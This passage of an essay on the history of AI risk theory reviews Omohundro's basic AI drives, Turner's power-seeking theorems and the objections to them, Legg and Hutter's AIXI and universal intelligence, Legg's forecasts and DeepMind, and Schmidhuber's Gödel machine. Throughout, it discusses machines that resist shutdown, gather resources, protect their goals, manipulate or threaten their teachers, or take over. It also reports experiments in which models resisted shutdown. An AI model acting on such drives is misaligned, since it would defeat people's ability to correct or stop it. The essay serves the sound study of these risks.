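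I find these objections persuasive against the prediction that every AI system will converge on one design, but less persuasive against the individual drives. A robot needs only a goal that it pursues fairly steadily and some understanding of what its off switch does to work out that it can't finish a job while switched off, even if its preferences aren't perfectly consistent.

Armstrong and his co-authors also used people as a counterexample. Many people avoid self-improvement or turn down powerful careers, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning made a person fitter to serve Satan. Readers replied that someone who gives up a useful thing for something they value more is behaving as Omohundro's theory predicts. People are a poor test of the theory either way. They generally avoid death and collect resources, but evolution would have made them do so whatever their goals.

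Müller asked whether a superintelligence would be an agent with goals. That was a fair doubt in 2014, and it still applies to a system that only answers questions. Omohundro replied that military and economic competition would push people to build machines that react quickly and decide for themselves. He was right on this point, since companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

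*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, called the drives fantasies and took Omohundro to be describing AI that already existed. An ordinary chess program would indeed never resist being unplugged, because, like the Roomba, it has no representation of its plug. But Omohundro's claim was about sufficiently advanced systems, which would have a model of the world beyond the board. He often used chess robots as examples, which invited the misunderstanding.

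In his short talks, Omohundro also said little about downsides and timing, either of which can reverse the result. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the chess robot's owner will catch it trying to disable the switch and scrap it. Its expected wins then fall to 0.75 × 855, or about 641, and it does better to leave the switch alone. Or suppose the robot values each day's wins half as much as the previous day's. All 100 days of play are then worth only 18 points. Leaving the switch alone gives 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, while a five-day delay to disable it cuts the 18 to about 0.6.

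So oversight and short horizons both help, but both have limits. An impatient robot would still disable a switch if that took only a minute. A company that wants a machine to run a two-year research project can't build one whose goals extend only to the end of the week. And a robot that behaves well because it expects its owner to catch it may stop once it no longer expects to be caught.

### Theorems about power

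Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the chess robot with a general model in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In it, an agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They asked what behavior would be best under most ways of assigning rewards to states, rather than under one particular goal.

Their measure of a state's power is the average value of the best plan available from it:

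POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front scales the total to a single step. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent in a permanent shutdown state gets the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent destinations takes the better one, which averages 2/3. With three destinations, the average rises to 3/4.

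Turner and colleagues' main result compares options by reassigning rewards among their outcomes. If an agent can either be shut down or stay permanently in one of two rooms, and the three outcomes are given rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a room is the best outcome in four of the six possible assignments. With nine rooms, staying on is best in nine assignments out of ten. They proved more generally that if one option leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, and that set contains a copy of the smaller one, the first option is optimal under at least as many assignments as the second. They also showed that the link between power and optimality does not hold merely by definition, since in one of their examples a move towards a state with power 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than a move towards one with power 2/3.

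An optimal agent is a mathematical ideal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. They required only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, could redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that trained systems tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. The theorem does not establish to what extent real training produces systems that optimize that reward.

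### The philosophers' objections

Since 2024, philosophers have examined which conclusions such arguments can support. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but none towards staying alive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he would put the odds of the agent's choices promoting its own survival at no better than even.

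In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) was more sympathetic to Omohundro. He defined power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. A destroyed agent can't choose anything, so it has only one such set of probabilities. If a surviving agent could produce the same set by doing nothing, survival can only add to its options, and an agent with random goals is at least as likely to prefer survival to destruction as the reverse. Tarsney acknowledges that this condition is an idealization, since even an idle robot takes up space, and people may act differently because it is there.

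He also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will prefer the first option, because it avoids that outcome for certain rather than with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, because it has a 1/2 chance of getting it rather than 1/3. No single ranking of the two options predicts both agents' preferences.

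Tarsney concluded that the theory is most informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, since being able to do almost anything helps with almost any goal. It may predict very little in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Much of the disagreement about Omohundro's spaceship is therefore about whether a future machine would face rivals able to stop it.

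In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even a sound theorem would leave most of the case for catastrophe unproved. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that AI will disempower humanity therefore requires showing that machines will pursue power even if that means harming people or breaking the law. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would gather resources in ways that harm others, but their theorems do not prove it.

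He also turned the counting argument around by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more possible futures than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same is conceding that the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. This is a serious problem for any attempt to derive probabilities from the theorem, but less of one for Omohundro, who started from a particular goal and asked what would serve it. If a robot's goal is to win chess games, going to Dreamland would not help, however large it is.

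Thorstad's other objection is that training does not set an AI system's values at random. Most rearrangements of his own values would have him rob old ladies instead of helping them across the street, but it is not luck that he helps them, because his upbringing did not set his values at random either. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. This shows that a language model can recognize a bad interpretation of a goal, which Omohundro's chess robot could not. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it worked towards a goal for weeks and nobody asked it about the ethics.

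Omohundro had allowed for this kind of training when he defined a drive as a tendency that remains unless somebody counteracts it. But he often left out that qualification, and he told his Memphis audience flatly that a chess robot would resist being turned off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more careful account, in which a system may score continued operation above shutdown and still not resist, because resistance also requires a policy that acts on the preference and some way to affect the switch. The arguments are a reason to look for self-protective behaviour, but they do not establish that any particular trained system has a stable motive to survive.

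*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that for many years nobody knew whether real AI systems would behave as Omohundro had described. Some current models have now resisted shutdown in experiments, though not consistently.

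## What did Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter conclude from a theory of universal intelligence?

Omohundro's argument about what a very capable machine would do included no exact measure of capability. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg developed one at the Dalle Molle Institute, an AI laboratory near Lugano in Switzerland, where Legg was Hutter's doctoral student. They started from a theory of an ideal agent that nobody can build. Legg concluded that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. Two years after finishing his thesis, he co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to create intelligent machines.

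### Favouring simple explanations

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8, where the expected answer is 10. But Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. Both rules fit the data equally well. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler explanation, a principle called Occam's razor.

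In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff expressed this preference mathematically. He treated every possible explanation as a computer program that prints the data, and halved a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program for counting in twos took 20 bits and the shortest for the longer formula took 50, their weights would be 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻⁵⁰, which makes the odds about a billion to one. Each new number then eliminates every program that predicted something else. If the fifth number turns out to be 58, counting in twos is ruled out, however much weight it had. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that this might count as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction if it were possible to compute.

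### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only makes predictions. An astronomer's forecasts don't move the planets, but a chess player's moves change what happens next. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined the method with expected utility to get an agent that acts. He later called it AIXI. In each cycle AIXI takes an action, and its surroundings return an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its action in cycle k by this rule:

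aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program that might be running the agent's world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so 2^−ℓ(q) is Solomonoff's weight.
- Σ(q) adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history of observations and rewards, o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, in response to the agent's actions. The history has to include everything that has already happened, so programs that got the past wrong no longer count.
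- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the last cycle, m.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) adds up the possible results of an action, and max(aₘ) picks the best action at a later step. The two kinds of sign alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next.
- arg max(aₖ) is the action that comes out best.

AIXI therefore starts out knowing nothing about its world and learns by elimination. Hutter proved several results in its favour, including that no other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in some. This result turned out to mean little, because in 2015 Hutter and his student Jan Leike proved that the same is true of every agent, even one that acts foolishly.

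Nobody can run AIXI. To weigh the programs correctly, a computer would have to determine which of them will ever produce the right output, but some run forever, and nobody can tell in advance that they will. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, described the rule as "limit-computable", which means that a computer could keep improving its guess at the right action but might never be able to confirm that it had found it. The search through possible futures is also too large to carry out. With four actions and ten possible results of each, looking 20 steps ahead involves 40²⁰ sequences, or about 10³².

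### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter then used the theory to measure agents. They collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In mathematical form, this becomes

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

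Suppose there were only three environments. One rewards an agent for pressing the left of two buttons, another rewards it for alternating between them, and the third is chess. Below are invented scores for a chess program and a simple learner that remembers its last two moves.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
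| Alternating buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.188 | 0.325 |

The learner easily ranks higher, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter judged Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, in the same way. They noted that Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

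The example also shows a weakness of the measure, since nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments too simple to be of interest. Perfect chess added less than 0.001 to the program's score, and the true weight would be much smaller because a real description of chess would take far more than ten bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights depend.

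The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to highly intelligent machines. In a 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI start out assigning such a high probability to endless punishment for any departure from its routine that it never experiments, and so never gets the evidence that would correct it.

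Legg and Hutter didn't care whether a high-scoring machine was conscious or understood anything. They would have accepted an absurdly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Moravec's reviewers had spent much of their time on John Searle's argument that a computer can't understand, but under Legg and Hutter's definition, whether a machine understands has no bearing on what it can do.

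### What an approximation could play

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) showed that AIXI was more than pure theory by presenting a working program, MC-AIXI, that ran on an ordinary workstation. The program samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It combines a large family of simple models, rather than every possible program, and gives simpler models more weight, as AIXI does. Each model predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, at most 96 in the paper's tests.

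The same program, MC-AIXI, learned several games without being told the rules. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, an agent that opens the likelier door can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it should listen again. If the second report agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to 97%, and the agent can expect about 6.7 points from opening the door. MC-AIXI came close to the best possible play after 25,000 cycles of experience.

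It also mastered a three-card version of poker, and noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, though that took half a million cycles. Its hardest test was a version of *Pac-Man* in which it could see only the walls beside it, ghosts and food in a straight line from it, and whether there was food nearby. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound.

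In 2012 Hutter remarked that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. Three years later DeepMind came close with a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It played more than half of them about as well as a professional games tester or better. Legg worked on the program, as did Joel Veness and David Silver, who had co-written the MC-AIXI paper. The theory had given its followers a goal and a way to test progress, but the new program used a neural network and owed little to the AIXI formula.

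### What was left of the tool view

In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent's rewards come from outside. Oren Etzioni, who later complained that people who feared AI confused intelligence with autonomy, was therefore right that intelligence doesn't create goals. But a machine that succeeds in a very wide range of environments will also succeed in many that contain obstacles, and a person could be one of those obstacles.

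The definition also doesn't favour any particular goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong used AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent that could have almost any aim. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter argued that the definition measures what matters for control. If two agents in the same environment have conflicting goals and one is much more intelligent, that one will usually get its way.

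This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though the score doesn't quite measure danger. It is a weighted average over all computable environments, with most of the weight on trivial ones, and people live in only one. A machine that was brilliant at persuasion, finance and computer security but hopeless at everything else might score poorly and still be very hard to stop.

The definition also gives no reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum. AIXI gets the highest possible score, and Legg and Hutter suggested that people, whose brains are specialized for human senses, might not even score especially well compared with some learning programs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) was more cautious. He saw no good argument that people are near the maximum, but couldn't rule it out. He added that near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might still decide who survives,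 as split seconds decide a race.

Someone who held the tool view could accept all this and reply that nobody has to build an agent. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's suggestion that AI research could become superhuman through a growing collection of specialized tools, none of which pursues long-term plans. They also report the worry that competing companies would find agents too useful to resist. The mathematics describes what an ideal agent would do, so it can't settle whether people will choose to build one.

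Hutter considered what might happen if someone put an AIXI brain in a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO and let teachers reward or punish it. He expected it to listen to its teachers, since that would bring rewards sooner, and to improve itself. He also expected it to manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. He thought it probably wouldn't hack its own reward system, although other theorists had argued the year before that such an agent would. He left open whether a pure reward maximizer would be friendly or a psychopath, and wrote that some of these questions needed rigorous study before anyone risked the experiment.

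### The end of Legg's thesis

Legg defended *Machine Super Intelligence* in June 2008 before a committee that included Jürgen Schmidhuber. Most of the thesis is mathematics. In the last chapter, Legg considers whether superintelligent machines are possible, how people might develop them and whether building them is a good idea.

In a passage quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Legg concluded that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power" because it could, by definition, achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He thought that people might avert a disaster and enjoy unprecedented prosperity if they prepared carefully in advance, whereas Good had hoped that the machine itself would explain how to control it.

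Legg proved in his thesis that no simple algorithm can be an extremely powerful predictor, according to the USI Faculty of Informatics' announcement of his defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Complicated algorithms that powerful do exist, but nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. This makes preparation look harder, because somebody could build an extremely powerful predictor without being able to prove beforehand how powerful it was. The theorem also rules out a superintelligent algorithm short enough to fit on a page, but that is less of an obstacle to modern AI than it seems, because a short training program can produce a very complicated system from enormous amounts of data.

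### Hutter on competition and cheap lives

*Can Intelligence Explode?* is less practical. Hutter began with an old argument that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, but then they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Hutter thought that physics would stop the process before speed became infinite, but that it could still transform the planet.

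Hutter doubted that anyone would experience this as an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. People outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening in the society. If it stayed within a fixed amount of matter, outsiders could watch it safely. If it kept turning more matter into computers, they would have to compete with it for resources, and he thought they could probably do nothing but flee for a short time.

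People might choose the first machines' goals, Hutter wrote, but "ultimately we will lose control" as machines designed further machines. Those that sought more computing power would get more of it and spread, and the others would disappear. Before long nearly all would be competing for resources, and they would use violence whenever it benefited them. Omohundro had derived resource-seeking from what a single agent needs to reach its goal, whereas Hutter derived it from selection among many agents, so his argument works even if most of them start out with modest goals.

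Hutter's argument assumes that nobody can police the competition. He recognized that a powerful world government, or a single mind, might prevent it at the cost of privacy and freedom, but he set those cases aside and considered only worlds shaped by evolutionary pressure. He declined to say whether such a future was desirable, and asked whether people could overcome evolutionary forces. Moravec had been equally sure that competition would prevail, but neither of them showed that it had to.

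Hutter expected life to lose some of its value long before any intelligence explosion. People value a life partly because raising and educating someone takes years of work, and he thought this reason would fade if anyone could copy a digital person as easily as a file. Governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him did the same research almost for free. Someone with a backup from yesterday could try a lethal sport and lose only a day. He suggested that it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, experiment on or even kill digital minds.

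This is a plausible forecast of how people would behave, but it is weak as ethics because the cost of replacing someone is a poor guide to how much their life matters to them. A backup may make death less of a loss, but it doesn't reduce the suffering of a copy used in an experiment. Hutter also said he believed any sufficiently intelligent system would be conscious. If he was right, the society he described would treat conscious beings as disposable, perhaps in enormous numbers.

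### The Halloween scenario

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a two-hour talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of its 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s, desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations a second, and researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then work on brain-like AI, some with time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. He predicted that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

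On his blog in 2009, Legg criticized the view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, that only one centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. He thought that betting everything on a single, tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. Instead, he proposed an organization that would work like a venture capital firm, funding several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while studying safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that design as safe as possible.

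The plan fits badly with the danger described in the Halloween talk, a sudden jump when a group moved an almost human-level program to a much larger computer. The plan works only if progress is slow enough for the parent organization to notice and change course, and if one of its own teams is in the lead.

Legg gave more forecasts to Alexander Kruel in 2011. He put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no catastrophe intervened. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. In an earlier comment addressed to Yudkowsky, Legg had written that very little could stop such a machine on a mission.

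Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease a close second. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he was also nervous that once more people were, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

By the time of that interview, Legg was helping to run DeepMind, an AI company he had co-founded in London in 2010. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had proposed a group of competing teams, but DeepMind was a single company with one research programme.

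Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* notes that the founders required Google to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members. According to later press accounts, the board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Four months later, Musk helped found a rival laboratory, OpenAI, partly because he didn't trust Google with the technology.

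DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would have given them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Legg now leads an internal council on the safety of human-level AI, but the council can't overrule Google, as an outside board was meant to be able to do.

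### Did he bring the danger nearer?

Legg thought advanced AI might have a 50% chance of killing everyone, yet he started a company to build it. He owed people an explanation, and he gave Kruel part of one. He saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers who don't know how human-level AI will work can't say much about how to make it safe. His Halloween scenario suggests another reason. If many groups would be close to human-level AI by the early 2020s anyway, a cautious researcher who stayed out would leave the work to people who worried less.

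Some evidence supports the first argument. In 2017 Legg and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI showed that people could train an agent by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips of its behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. Researchers could not have tested this on the programs of 2000. But the same method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money and competitors. Understanding how a machine might work is also different from building one, as a reader of the interview objected.

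It is harder to know what would have happened without DeepMind. Researchers in Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012 without its help, and other companies were already hiring. But DeepMind's success and its sale to Google were among the reasons for founding OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic. Legg's company therefore helped start the kind of arms race he had feared. That doesn't show he was wrong to join in, since a cautious leader may be better than a reckless one. But being in front only helps if the leader can slow down when safety requires it, and the ethics board was DeepMind's main attempt to make sure somebody could insist on it.

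### Legg's forecasts so far

Legg has changed his mind very little. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In late 2025 he gave the same odds for what he called "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. He also told Patel that trying to contain a very powerful system was unlikely to work, so people would have to build it to understand ethics and reason carefully about what to do. This is consistent with his definition of intelligence, under which a system can be highly intelligent without having good goals.

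His Halloween assumptions were mostly sound. The first supercomputer to perform a quintillion operations a second went into service in 2022. By then a home graphics card could perform about a quadrillion, though only in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Deep learning did become powerful, but engineers achieved this without copying the brain's reward system. He was right that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI, and there still isn't one in late 2026. Developers can make their systems behave much better, but they can't guarantee that the behaviour will last as the systems grow more capable.

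At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted that within eight years somebody would build a simple general system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind released Gato in 2022, about three years later than he predicted. It could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg told Kruel that a team of people would probably scale up the first human-level system before it began to improve itself. People have done most of the scaling so far, though AI now does a growing share of the research.

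In another interview that *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020 and thought that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened." The boom came roughly on time. By 2026 AI systems could outperform most people at much intellectual work but still made mistakes that few people would make, and researchers disagreed about whether they had reached human level.

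## Did Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-improving machine offer a form of safety?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the examiners of Legg's thesis, led research groups in Munich and Lugano that developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google and Microsoft used for speech and translation by 2014. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects some of his replies to questions in 2015. He recalled that as a boy he had wanted to build an artificial scientist much smarter than himself and let it do the remaining work. His most ambitious plan for such a machine was a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement. He later suggested that this rule gave people a chance to decide what a superintelligence would want.

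### How the machine works

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share one computer. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, while the other searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite both.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that it takes to be true. They describe:

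- the hardware, down to how each instruction changes the memory;
- the machine's initial software;
- whatever the builders know about its surroundings, which may be only a range of possibilities;
- the rewards and costs of particular inputs and actions;
- the rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. In the simplest version, each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, as in Solomonoff's method. A three-bit program gets one step of computing in the third round, two in the fourth and 128 in the tenth. These programs can extend a proof only by citing an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so they cannot add an invalid step. They also write new code that could replace the machine's current software.

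The machine hands control to the new code once it has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is expected utility under the machine's current utility function. Time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and handing over take time.

### One rewrite

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that earns its reward by pressing a lever. Suppose it runs for 1,000 steps and gets a point for each press, but its initial program spends the first 600 steps on elaborate preparations that earn nothing. At step 100, its proof searcher finds a program that only presses the lever. If that program takes over after step 110, it will press the lever on each of the remaining 890 steps and earn 890 points. If the machine doesn't switch then, it will miss at least one press and earn at most 889. The searcher can prove both facts, so the machine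 switches. The new program can delete the proof searcher, since there is nothing left to improve.

The machine had to compare 890 with 889, not with the 400 points its old program would have earned, because not switching includes continuing the search, which might find a better program. A proof in favour of switching therefore has to show that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber called each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that the machine has proved it would lose by waiting for another program, though the new one need not be the best imaginable.

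Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the lever breaks after 200 presses, and the builders' axioms ruled that out, the machine will have discarded the software it now needs because of a valid proof.

### What the initial goal protects

People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promised enormous rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its current utility function. Omohundro later expected capable machines in general to protect their goals, which Schmidhuber's machine had to do by design.

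Schmidhuber stated the safety claim most plainly in a 2015 Reddit answer that *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes. Because the machine judges every change by its initial utility function, he wrote, "in the beginning you have a chance of setting it on the 'right' path." This would be valuable because a machine's goal, even if good at first, could drift over thousands of rewrites. A Gödel machine with true axioms would rule out rewrites that served the original goal less well.

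But it would protect a bad goal just as well. If the builders scored a robot vacuum cleaner by the dirt it picks up, the searcher could prove that dumping dirt and collecting it again is an improvement. The robot would then reject a better scoring rule for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would reject a change that made it prefer checkers. Schmidhuber's design has no step for checking whether the utility function is the one people wanted.

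The proof requirement also applies only to the machine's software, not to its conduct. Schmidhuber suggested that a machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster computers, "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment". If its output rises in proportion to its speed, the new computers need to be only a little over 11% faster to make up for the lost decade. He presented this as a benefit of the design, whereas Omohundro later saw such resource-gathering as a source of danger.

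### Why the proofs may never come

The machine could take far too long to find its first proof. Schmidhuber showed that his searcher takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed by the fastest program that could write the proof, but that constant is one divided by the share of time the searcher initially gives that program. For a 1,000-bit program, the size of about 125 characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would soon speed up its searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof for that first improvement. He also left open which useful theorems builders should supply at the start so that the machine would not have to prove them.

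Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the usefulness of an improvement is one of those statements, the machine must ignore the improvement. Schmidhuber was untroubled by this because he thought humans could not do much in such cases either. But people routinely improve programs without proving anything, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps, and engineers built most of modern AI this way. Machines have become very good at proving theorems since 2003, but this helps only if somebody can write down the relevant facts as axioms, and nobody can do that for the likely effect of a new tool on a large neural network.

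Another obstacle arises when the machine considers a successor that will also act on proofs. The successor is worth having only if it will think of things the machine hasn't, so the machine can't check the successor's future decisions one by one. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be good.

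If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the machine cannot justify the middle step. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a set of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable from them, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. The machine therefore cannot establish that a decision it has not yet examined would be good if its own axioms proved it good. It would have to prove each such decision good beforehand, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

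Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty for self-modifying AI in 2013. A machine can avoid it by choosing a successor with weaker axioms, because its own stronger axioms let it prove that the successor is trustworthy. But each generation then has weaker axioms than the one before, so if the first machine starts ten levels up, only ten such steps are possible.

Simply letting the machine trust its successors causes a different problem, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014. Suppose a machine must press a button once, on any day it likes. It reasons that it need not press the button today, because its successor will make sure it gets pressed. The successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. In 2016 researchers found a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that largely comes to trust its own future estimates,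 but the method is far too slow to use in a real machine.

Schmidhuber could fairly reply that this does not make his theorem false. Any proof that satisfies his rule already takes all later rewrites into account, and a machine that finds no such proof keeps its old software. That is a safe way to fail if it is the only machine, but if other people's machines improve by trial and error, without proofs, they will overtake it.

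### Other people's machines

Schmidhuber saw a limit to his safety claim. In Alexander Kruel's 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quoted one of his own papers, which said that all attempts to ensure "there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed." He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving machines, many users would plug in their own utility functions, some of which would conflict with what humans want. The machines would compete, physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals spread, and the survivors would then define which values had been good.

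This is Hutter's argument from selection, applied to a machine whose goal never changes. It is a serious objection to relying on Gödel machines for safety, since perfectly preserving a machine's goal doesn't help if the machine loses to its competitors. But the argument fits badly with another of Schmidhuber's answers. Kruel asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days. Schmidhuber replied "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed to be almost there. One reader objected that a machine which improved that fast would probably take over before it had any competitors. In that case the first machine's initial utility function would matter enormously, and so would Schmidhuber's chance to set it on the right path. Another reader pointed out that the world is big, and that a machine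 without physical means might face many practical delays.

In the same interview, Schmidhuber made his best-known remark on the subject. When asked for the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out, he wrote "Low for the next few months." He was probably joking, and the answer doesn't cover the decades in which he expected fast self-improvement. He also said that most of his colleagues didn't think the risks were relevant yet, and guessed that AI was less predictable than other threats to human survival.

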